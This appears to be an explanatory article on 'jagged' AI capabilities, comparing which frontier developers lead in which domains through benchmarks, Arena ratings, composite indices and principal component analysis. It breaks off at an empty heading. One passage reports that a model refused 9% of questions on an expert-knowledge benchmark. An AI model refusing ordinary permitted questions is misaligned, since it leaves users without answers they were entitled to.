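# Uneven capabilities and domain-specific leads among frontier AI developers

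## What it means to lead when abilities are uneven

Frontier AI developers are the companies whose best model is at or near the highest measured capability of its time. Their ranking differs from one kind of task to another. One may have the best model for writing software, another for mathematics, and a third for work with images and video. Journalists, investors and governments nevertheless often describe one company as "ahead", as though a single ranking covered every task. Whether there is one frontier or several depends partly on how people measure models and partly on which abilities they think matter.

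A small group of companies develops frontier AI models. In the United States, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini through its laboratory Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known for its Llama models. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek are not far behind. Both have released many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run them.

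### Three ways of scoring a model

The simplest score is a percentage on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On ClockBench, which tests the reading of analog clocks, the top model got 50.1% of the answers right and people got 90.1%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Such a percentage means little outside its own test. The best result on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, was 66.3%, but this doesn't show that models are better at using computers than at reading clocks, because ClockBench may simply be harder. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once the leading models all score near the top, the test no longer separates them, and if the questions end up in the training data, scores can rise without any improvement in ability.

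A second method relies on people's preferences. On the website Arena, a visitor enters a request, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one. The site converts the wins and losses into a rating similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. In March 2026, Stanford HAI found Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494, OpenAI at 1,481, Alibaba at 1,449, DeepSeek at 1,424 and Meta at 1,335. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. On the Elo scale, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI corresponds to winning about 53 votes in 100. In early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, which corresponds to about 76 votes in 100. The leading developers are now much closer together, and Stanford HAI expects competition to shift towards cost, reliability and performance in particular domains.

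Votes have their own weaknesses. According to a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, companies can privately test several variants of a model, and extra data from Arena conversations improves a model's results on Arena-style tests. Some of a high rating may therefore reflect adaptation to Arena.

The third method is a composite index, which makes one number out of many benchmarks. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which draws on 41 benchmarks. Its statistical core comes from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different papers. If enough students sit both paper A and paper B, their results reveal which paper is harder, and the examiners can then place everyone on a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, applies this idea to AI by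 estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. (Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and collaborated on it; Epoch AI has full rights over the index itself.)

Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks, and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain.

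That warning applies more widely. A rating from Arena depends on what its visitors happen to ask for, and a composite index depends on which benchmarks its makers include. Epoch AI infers the difficulty of its benchmarks statistically, but it chooses the benchmarks itself, preferring diverse, economically valuable and widely used ones. Both methods produce an overall order by weighting different abilities, though some weightings are more explicit than others.

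### Profiles, domain leads and dominance

It is hard to say which developer leads when each is ahead in a different domain, meaning a family of related tasks. In a hypothetical example, developer A's best model scores 80% on a coding benchmark and 60% on a mathematics benchmark, while developer B's scores 70% and 75%. A developer's capability profile is its list of scores across domains, before averaging. A has the domain lead in coding because it scores higher than B there, regardless of how they rank in other domains, and B has the domain lead in mathematics.

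A plain average puts B ahead of A overall, by 72.5 to 70, but A comes first if coding counts for more than 60% of the total. A software company and a mathematics department could therefore use the same four scores to choose different models, and both be right.

Now suppose B releases a new model that scores 80% in coding and still scores 75% in mathematics. B has caught up with A in coding and remains better in mathematics. This is dominance, which means being at least as good as a rival in every domain and better in at least one. B now ranks first under any weighting that gives mathematics some importance, so we don't need to decide how much mathematics matters relative to coding. We also don't need a common scale for the two tests, because dominance depends only on the order within each domain.

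If two developers have different capability profiles and neither dominates, each is better than the other in at least one domain. Either can then come first overall if a domain where it leads gets nearly all the weight. So we can say who is ahead without choosing weights only when one developer dominates. In all other cases, the ranking depends partly on a judgment about which domains matter most.

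How often one developer dominates another depends on the number of domains and on how closely abilities move together. If a separate coin toss settled the order of two developers in each domain, one of them would dominate half the time with two domains, once in 16 times with five, and once in 512 times with ten. If a single underlying ability determined every score, the stronger developer would always dominate. Real developers must lie somewhere between these extremes, and evidence is needed to determine where. The definition of dominance is strict. A developer that is well ahead in nine domains and half a point behind in the tenth does not dominate, even though half a point may be well within the test's error. An analyst can also make dominance less likely by dividing the domains more finely.

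If different developers lead in different domains, capability looks more evenly spread among them than a single leaderboard suggests. But if one domain counts for much more than the others, its leader may be ahead in the sense that matters most.

### Where "jagged" comes from

People in the field usually call uneven ability "jagged". The word goes back to a 2023 field experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), that tested how access to AI affected 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The AI was GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, the most capable model available at the time. The working paper was posted in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026.

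Each consultant first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing good prompts. The experiment had two arms. In the first, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and worked through 18 tasks, from dividing up the market to drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do such work well. In the second, 373 consultants advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that the spreadsheet looked complete but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4, given the materials and plain instructions, reached the wrong conclusion.

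On the shoe tasks, AI helped a great deal. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and received grades for quality that were 32% higher on average. (Dell'Acqua had given a figure of 40% in 2023, in VentureBeat's *Enterprise workers gain 40 percent performance boost from GPT-4, Harvard study finds*.) On the brand case AI did harm:

| Condition | Mean quality grade, shoe tasks (1–10) | Correct answers, brand case |
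|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.38 | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 5.68 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 with prompting introduction | 5.86 | 60% |

The consultants who got an introduction to prompting did worst on the brand case, although the difference between them and the group with GPT-4 alone is statistically weak. Both AI groups finished sooner than the control group. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations clearer and more persuasive, even when the consultants had chosen the wrong brand.

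Both arms of the experiment used realistic consulting work that the researchers had designed to be similarly complex. Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded that AI has a "jagged technological frontier", a boundary that people cannot locate by how hard a task feels. The experiment is good evidence that such a boundary existed but much weaker evidence about its shape, because only one task lay outside it and the researchers had designed that task to do so. The results come from a 2023 model and are now out of date. Since every participant with AI used the same model, the study could not show any difference between developers.

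The phrase "jagged intelligence" came a little later. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the mailing list of the American Dialect Society, traces it to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on 25 July 2024. Karpathy wanted a word for the fact that leading models could solve complex mathematical problems but give the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. Within three minutes Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have seen the paper before.

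In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) attributes uneven abilities to how models are trained. He writes that during 2025 developers put much of their computing power into a form of training in which a program checks the model's answers automatically and rewards the correct ones. This works for mathematics and code puzzles but much less well where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, so abilities "spike" around the checkable domains. Benchmarks are checkable almost by design. Karpathy thinks that teams inevitably build training tasks close to the benchmarks, and he has lost trust in the scores as a result. He does not compare companies, but if peaks appear where a developer chooses to train, developers that choose differently should end up with different peaks.

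In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans examines what uneven ability means for someone using a single model. He compares the model to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it can certainly do. The planks sag between pylons, and longer spans are more dangerous to cross. If a bridge has one span of 2 metres and one of 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the longer span, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Doubling the number of pylons halves both spans but keeps their proportions the same, which is how Gans explains why surprising failures persist while average scores improve.

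### Uneven compared with whom

All of these authors have people in mind as the standard of comparison. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper. They call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept" and measure a model's score on each task by its distance from the human average. People are also better at some tasks than others, so a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses counts as smooth on this definition, however uneven its raw scores. So does a model that is better than people by the same margin on every task.

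There is little doubt that the models of 2025 were jagged in this first sense. A version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that year, while the best model on ClockBench misread about half the clocks. Mitchell (2026) points out in *Jagged Intelligence* that a person who has one skill often has similar skills, but that the same can't be assumed of AI. This difference makes it hard to rate people and models on one scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both.

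The second sense compares developers with one another rather than with people. A developer's profile is jagged in this sense if its lead or lag against its rivals changes from domain to domain. Unevenness relative to people does not imply unevenness relative to rivals. Two models with identical scores in every domain could both win gold medals in mathematics and fail at reading clocks. Both would be extremely jagged compared with humans, but neither would lead the other in any domain. The reverse inference is safer. If each model stood at a constant distance from human ability in every domain, the higher one would lead in all of them, so for each to lead in some domains, at least one must be uneven compared with people.

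Whether there is one frontier or several depends only on differences between developers' models. Failures with clocks and decimals, which writers often cite as proof that AI is jagged, are irrelevant to this question if every developer's model fails in the same way. Answering it requires results from tests that several developers' models have taken under similar conditions.

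## Which developer leads in which domain: published scores

Arena comes closest to giving every developer the same test, and it keeps a separate leaderboard for each kind of request. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology news site, gives the standings for 23–29 November 2026 with their margins of error. Google led in general chat. Anthropic led in front-end design (building the part of a website that users see) and in agent tasks (multi-step work with software tools). OpenAI led in image generation. The previous week's digest (IT之家, 2026) prints the full leaderboard for video generation, which Google led.

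The digests do not cover mathematics, puzzles or expert knowledge, so evidence on those comes from fixed benchmarks. Developers ran many of these tests on their own models. TecAdmin (2026), a roundup of November's releases, lists the scores that Anthropic published with its new top model, Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's mathematics score. The ARC Prize Foundation reported an outside measurement on puzzles in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the rival score from July.

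In the table below, the rival is the best model from a different developer. Claude Opus 5.5 is two points behind Fable 5.2 in front-end design, for instance, but it is not listed as the rival because Anthropic makes both. A dash marks a row where these sources give no other developer's score.

| Domain (test) | Leader | Best rival | Gap | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (Arena) | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon: 1,527 ±10 | Meta, Muse Wonder: 1,512 ±6 | 15 | Arena |
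| Front-end design (Arena) | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2: 1,822 ±15 | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon: 1,769 ±15 | 53 | Arena |
| Agent tasks (Arena) | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2: 27.4% ±3 | Google, Gemini 4 Neon: 18.3% ±2.5 | 9.1 | Arena |
| Image generation (Arena) | OpenAI, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst: 1,430 ±5 | Microsoft, MAI Image 2.7: 1,378 ±8 | 52 | Arena |
| Video generation (Arena) | Google, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash: 1,540 ±16 | SpaceXAI, Grok Imagine Video 1.5: 1,488 ±19 | 52 | Arena |
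| Office workflows (AutomationBench) | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon: 53.9% | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2: 51.4% | 2.5 | Anthropic's own table |
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2: 69.9% | – | – | Anthropic |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam, with tools) | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2: 74.2% | – | – | Anthropic |
| Mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4), September | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: 98% | – | – | OpenAI's claim |
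| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-3), September | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July): 30.2% | 32.5 | ARC Prize Foundation |

Anthropic leads four of these rows, and Google and OpenAI lead three each. (SpaceXAI is the boards' name for Musk's xAI.)

### How solid the leads are

Arena's margins of error can show whether a gap between two ratings is larger than chance would produce. If the errors in the ratings are independent, the margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder in chat, that is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points, so Google's 15-point lead is only slightly larger than the margin. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 52 votes in 100. Carbon's rating rests on only 4,255 votes, against 17,102 for Muse Wonder. In front-end design the gap is 53 points, with a margin of about 21, which corresponds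 to winning about 58 votes in 100. The leads in agent tasks, images and video are also well outside their margins.

Google is the only developer with a model in the top ten on all five boards. OpenAI has no top-ten model in chat or video, Meta is in the top ten only in chat and video, and Anthropic has no top-ten model in images or video.

Google is also ahead of every Chinese developer on all five boards. The best Chinese model in chat is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max is the best Chinese model in front-end design, with 1,752, and in agent tasks, with 7.3% against Google's 18.3%. ByteDance has the best Chinese models for images (1,296 against Google's 1,305) and video (1,483 against 1,540). Google's leads in front-end design (17 points) and images (9 points) are uncertain because they are within the margins of error.

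Anthropic is likewise ahead of OpenAI in chat, front-end design and agent tasks, but OpenAI makes image models and has the best published scores in mathematics and abstract puzzles. OpenAI's latest release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November and did not change the company's place on Arena. It scores 1,761 in front-end design and 13.9% in agent tasks, both slightly below the older GPT-6 Astra but within the margins of error.

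A model can rank very differently in user votes and in tests. Souissi (2026) reports in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* that in early November GPT-6 Astra was third on the composite index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and 36th on Arena's chat board, while Meta's Muse Wonder was eighth on the index and third on Arena. In its survey of AI rankings, the South African news site TechCentral (2026) points out that people vote for answers they like, which are not always correct. This may explain part of the difference, but the index also covers much harder work than most visitors bring to a chat site.

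OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in a new test of professional work but did badly at software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked recent models on 206 tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis had built with 14 specialist data suppliers. The tasks cover eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law and software engineering. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects frontier models to have the most impact and left out others, such as government and real estate, so the overall order reflects that choice. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi gave the impression that Astra was more intelligent but a step back on many forms of usefulness, and still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5.

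### Where developers mark their own work

The coding row relies on Anthropic's figure for its own model, which TecAdmin compares only with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5 (62.3%). The headline of 新浪网's *全球最强AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, puts Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6 Astra in programming. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 65.4% on CursorBench 4.1, a benchmark that draws on 4,200 real sessions by software developers, while Opus 5.5 scored 58.1%. This does not show that Google is ahead of Fable 5.2, because Opus 5.5 is Anthropic's second-best model. OpenAI reported that its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a third test, FrontierCode 2.0, but that result compares only OpenAI's own models.

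Anthropic has the best claim to the coding lead in late November. The strongest independent evidence is its 53-point lead in front-end design, which is only one part of programming.

AutomationBench is a more convincing case, even though the figures also come from Anthropic, because Anthropic's own table shows Google's model ahead, a result it had little reason to invent. The software company Zapier made the test, which simulates office tasks across several applications. Google's lead is only 2.5 points, however, and scores are rising quickly. Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026) gives Anthropic's score for the previous Fable model as 31.4%, in early September. Anthropic gained 20 points in about ten weeks, so at that pace Google's lead equals about nine days of progress.

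FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems, is now too easy to compare the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, so a rival could be ahead by at most two points, whatever its real ability. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that the model went on to solve the one problem in the set that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. OpenAI was the first to reach that point, but harder problems are needed to tell whether it still leads in mathematics.

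The lead in expert knowledge is the least certain in the table. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions that specialists contributed because the leading models of the time could not answer them. In early July, according to TechCentral, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first on Scale AI's official leaderboard with 46.4%, in a statistical tie with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 44.3%. Anthropic claimed 53.3% for Claude Fable 5 at the time, but the model was not on that leaderboard. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 separately and got 53%, the highest score recorded until then. Anthropic's lead therefore had independent support in the summer, but the 74.2% for Fable 5.2 does not have it yet.

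### What changed since December 2025

A year earlier, the three largest American developers had all released new models within four weeks. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) compared them using the companies' own published scores. The table gives each company's best score, which for OpenAI and Google often comes from a version that spends longer on each question.

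| Benchmark | OpenAI (GPT-5.2) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5) | Google (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 80.0% | 80.9% | 76.2% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics, no tools) | 100% | about 94% | 95.0% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (mathematics) | 40.3% | – | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 54.2% | 37.6% | 45.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.2% | 87% | 93.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 36.6% | 25.2% | 41.0% |

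OpenAI led Anthropic by 6 to 17 points on every benchmark that both companies reported except SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic led by 0.9 points. Buntz also puts Anthropic first on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with 59.3%. Without these two coding tests, OpenAI would have ranked above Anthropic however the benchmarks were weighted.

OpenAI had the best published mathematics scores in December 2025 and again in September 2026. Anthropic led in coding in December 2025 and, as far as the evidence shows, in November 2026. OpenAI also led on abstract puzzles at the start and end of the period. Two of these three leads were interrupted in between.

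On ARC-AGI-3, models play unfamiliar games and are scored on how efficiently they learn the rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led in July with 30.2%, and the next-best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Within about six weeks, GPT-6 Astra had doubled Claude Opus 5's score. In coding, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was first in early July, with 59.1%, on Scale AI's independent leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real problems from software projects. Meta's Muse Spark followed with 55%, which TechCentral counts as a tie, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 51.9%. Anthropic's newest models were not yet on that leaderboard. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

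A lead on Terminal-Bench is hard to follow through a whole year because the benchmark has been replaced repeatedly. Opus 4.5 scored 59.3% on version 2.0 in December 2025, and Opus 5 was first on version 3.0 in July 2026 with 43.5%. In September, Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on version 4.0. In November, Google reported 57% on version 4.1 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, its fast and cheap model, compared with 18.2% for the model it replaced. Each version is a different test, and no single model has taken all of them, so these scores can't establish that Anthropic kept the lead.

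Google had the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in December 2025. By early July 2026 Anthropic had published a higher score, although Google was still first on the official board. In general chat, Anthropic was first on Arena's board in March 2026 and again in early July, when TechCentral found its models in the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon took first place at the start of October.

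Video probably changed the most, although the evidence comes from two different sites. In July, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was first on Artificial Analysis's board for video with sound, and Google's best entry, Veo 3.1, was tenth. Chinese developers held the top four places on the board for silent video. By November, Google's new Omni models held the top three places on Arena's video board, and Seedance 2.0 was fifth. Image generation was steadier. OpenAI led by more than 50 points on Artificial Analysis's board in July and on Arena's in November.

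### How long an overall lead lasts

Overall leads change faster than most of these domain leads. Epoch AI has worked out which model scored highest on its composite index, the ECI, on each day since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of the 17, at 98 days.

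The seven-week figure exaggerates how often one company overtakes another, because it counts changes of model, and often the developer stayed the same. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead on 12 September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until OpenAI replaced it with o1. OpenAI's lead lasted 194 days in all. In 2025, three OpenAI models led in succession: o3-pro for 58 days, GPT-5 for 61 days, and then GPT-5 Pro. On the scores that Epoch AI lists, OpenAI then lost the lead to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, regained it on 11 December with GPT-5.2 and still had it in June 2026.

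OpenAI's six-month run at the top is less impressive than it sounds, though, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the top estimated score as a change at the top. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day and scored 155.55 and 155.85. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 had 161.00, and the confidence interval around each score was more than 11 points wide. Anthropic could easily have been ahead for part of that time. Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also calculates the history from its current estimates, which shift slightly whenever it adds benchmarks, so the leader it shows for a past date may differ from the one people saw at the time.

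The lead changed at least as quickly in autumn 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on Arena's chat board on 27 September with 1,509, according to 杨, and Gemini 4 Argon passed it four days later with 1,525. Gemini 4 Carbon followed at the end of October. In the first week of November, Carbon led Opus 5.5 by 60 to 59 on Artificial Analysis's index, and then Fable 5.2 took first place with 65, according to the news site PYMNTS. At the end of November, Google was first on Arena's chat board, Anthropic on Artificial Analysis's index, and OpenAI on SemiAnalysis's test of professional work, all of which are presented as fairly broad rankings.

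### Harnesses, settings and missing scores

A score depends on both the model and its harness, the software, tools and instructions around it during the test. The largest known harness effect is on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation measured GPT-6 Astra on the same day at 62.7% with its standard harness, which is the same for all developers, and at 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference is larger than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in the table above. OpenAI's announcement gives the higher score. The lower score is better for comparing models, and the higher one is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's full system would get.

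Anthropic benefits in the same way. It used its own tools to get Fable 5's score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, while the best score on Scale AI's board was 59.1%. The newer model must account for part of the 21-point difference, but nobody can say how much until Scale AI runs it. Stanford HAI notes that outside evaluators have documented cases of models doing worse than their developers reported.

Even within one harness, a model's score depends on its effort setting, which controls how long it works before answering. On Arena's agent board, GPT-6 Astra scores 14.6% at its "max" setting. Claude Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of that at "max", with 19.1%, but about level with it at "high", with 13.9%.

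Safeguards affect scores too. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic offers a fallback in which the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers prompts that Fable 5 refuses. With the fallback on, Fable 5 was at or near the top of most rankings. When testers counted refusals as failures, or scored the two models separately, it ranked considerably lower. Both approaches are defensible, since a refusal leaves the user without an answer but is weak evidence of what the model could have done.

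Test conditions alone can change a score by as much as a new model does. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5 at 53% with the fallback on, while Anthropic later reported 57.8% without tools and 63.8% with them. Vellum, a software company that compared these figures, found that three Anthropic models scored within 1.4 points of one another with tools.

Vellum's comparison has no score for GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, and Buntz's FrontierMath row has only OpenAI's score. Such gaps are common and unlikely to be random. Epoch AI accepts that developers may choose which scores to publish to make a model look better. It tries to limit the effect by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they flatter the developer. If every developer published scores only for its strong domains, each would appear to lead somewhere, and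 the lead would look more divided than it is. But a missing score does not prove weakness, because the developer may not have run the test or may not sell a model that can take it. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, produces only text, so Anthropic has no score for images or video.

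## How much of the difference between models one factor explains

Because the published scores are incomplete, it is risky to infer leads from a table one row at a time. Statisticians can instead test how well a single number per model reproduces all the available scores. If it reproduced them perfectly, the same model would lead in every domain.

Psychologists developed this approach to study people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general factor, "general intelligence", explained this pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a general factor usually explains 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. The figure is often higher for AI models, but it depends heavily on which models and tests are included.

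### How principal component analysis works

The usual method is principal component analysis, which starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Because benchmarks have different scales, the analyst usually first subtracts each column's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A model one standard deviation above average then gets a 1 on any benchmark, easy or hard.

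The analyst next uses a computer to find a weight for each benchmark that makes the models' weighted total scores spread out as widely as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a wider spread. This weighted sum is the first principal component. The computer then finds another weighted sum that spreads the models as widely as possible without being correlated with the first, and repeats this until the components account for all the variation in the table.

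If all the weights in a component are positive, a model scores high on it by doing well across all the benchmarks. If some are negative, the component separates models that do well on one group of benchmarks from models that do well on another. A benchmark's weight reflects how closely its scores correlate with scores on the others, not how useful the tested ability is.

Analysts usually report the share of variance that a component explains, which depends partly on the number of benchmarks. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component explains r + (1 − r)/K of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 62.5% for four benchmarks and about 52% for thirty. Even four uncorrelated benchmarks would give 25%. A high share from a handful of benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a common factor than the same share from several dozen.

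### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an article from late 2025, reports this analysis for the scores behind the ECI. It includes only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and uses a model's best result where it had several reasoning settings. Many cells in the table were still empty, so the article fills each one with the average score of the five most similar models on that benchmark, giving closer matches more weight.

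The first component, which Epoch AI calls "general capability", explained about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest were fairly even, between 0.19 and 0.30. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, had the largest weight, followed by a coding test and a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest. The twelve benchmarks with the largest weights make up 80% of the total weight, and none of them tests whether a model can operate a computer, so the component does not represent all domains equally.

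The next component has both positive and negative weights. These are the largest:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
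| VPCT | Simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

Once general capability is accounted for, the largest remaining pattern in the table separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. A model scores high on this pattern if it is good at agentic tasks and, for its general level, weak at vision and hard mathematics. The researcher could not name the pattern until a colleague looked at the results and said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores were all from Anthropic, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-4o. Each group spans about a year of releases, so age does not explain the difference.

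Claudiness is still a weak pattern. Epoch AI compared each component with the components of random data in a table of the same shape. General capability was far larger than chance would produce, Claudiness was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Filling in missing scores may also make the pattern look more regular than it is. If the models most similar to a Claude model are mostly other Claude models, the method estimates its missing scores mostly from theirs.

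Epoch AI also calculated the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks, using the models tested on both. This is 1 if the two benchmarks put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for two of different kinds. Epoch AI's write-up swaps those last two figures in one passage, but its conclusion that benchmarks agree nearly as well across categories as within them implies that 0.79 is the figure within categories. The write-up also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.

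Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that if one mathematics benchmark agreed with another no better than with a geography quiz, the scores would give us no reason to believe in a separate mathematical ability. By that standard, Epoch AI's two figures do support separate abilities, but only just, since the gap between them is 0.11 and some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common.

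### Why old models make the general factor look stronger

These correlations come from models of very different ages. METR's test of how long a task a model can complete, for example, has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. GPT-2 XL would do worse than Claude Opus 4.5 on almost anything, so pairs like this increase the agreement between tests. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation of its correlations. It contrasts METR's test with Fiction.liveBench, which only covers models since December 2024 and so may rank some of them differently from other benchmarks.

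A correlation that is strong over a wide range of ability can be weak, or even negative, within a narrow part of it, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. Suppose developers A and B each release four generations of models. Both improve by 20 points per generation in both domains, but A is always 6 points ahead in coding and B is always 6 points ahead in mathematics. Coding and mathematics scores are then strongly correlated across all eight models but negatively correlated within each generation.

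| Generation | A, coding | A, mathematics | B, coding | B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 17 | 17 | 23 |
| 2 | 43 | 37 | 37 | 43 |
| 3 | 63 | 57 | 57 | 63 |
| 4 | 83 | 77 | 77 | 83 |

Neither developer dominated the other at any point, but an analyst who saw only the figures for all eight models would conclude that there was one frontier. Over those models, the correlation between coding and mathematics is 0.96, and the first component explains 98% of the variance. With only the last two generations, the correlation is 0.83 and the share is 92%. With only the newest generation, the correlation is −1, and the first component is coding minus mathematics instead of general ability.

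A strong general factor over many years of models mostly reflects the familiar fact that new models are better than old ones, so it is compatible with any amount of disagreement about who leads today.

Chance can also be mistaken for specialisation. If A and B were equally good at both subjects and chance moved every score by a few points, their order would change at random from test to test, and the correlation among the newest models would also be low. With specialisation, by contrast, the same developer keeps leading in the same domain. If a coin toss decided each of the eight orderings in the example, there would be a 1 in 128 chance that one developer always led in coding and the other always led in mathematics.

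Running the same analysis on today's leaders alone wouldn't solve the problem. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so a table of their best models has about six rows. Six rows can produce at most five components, however many benchmarks there are, and one odd result can change all of them. With so few models, it is better to compare each developer's score in a domain with its overall score, which Epoch AI's domain-specific indices make possible.

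### Taking out release date and size

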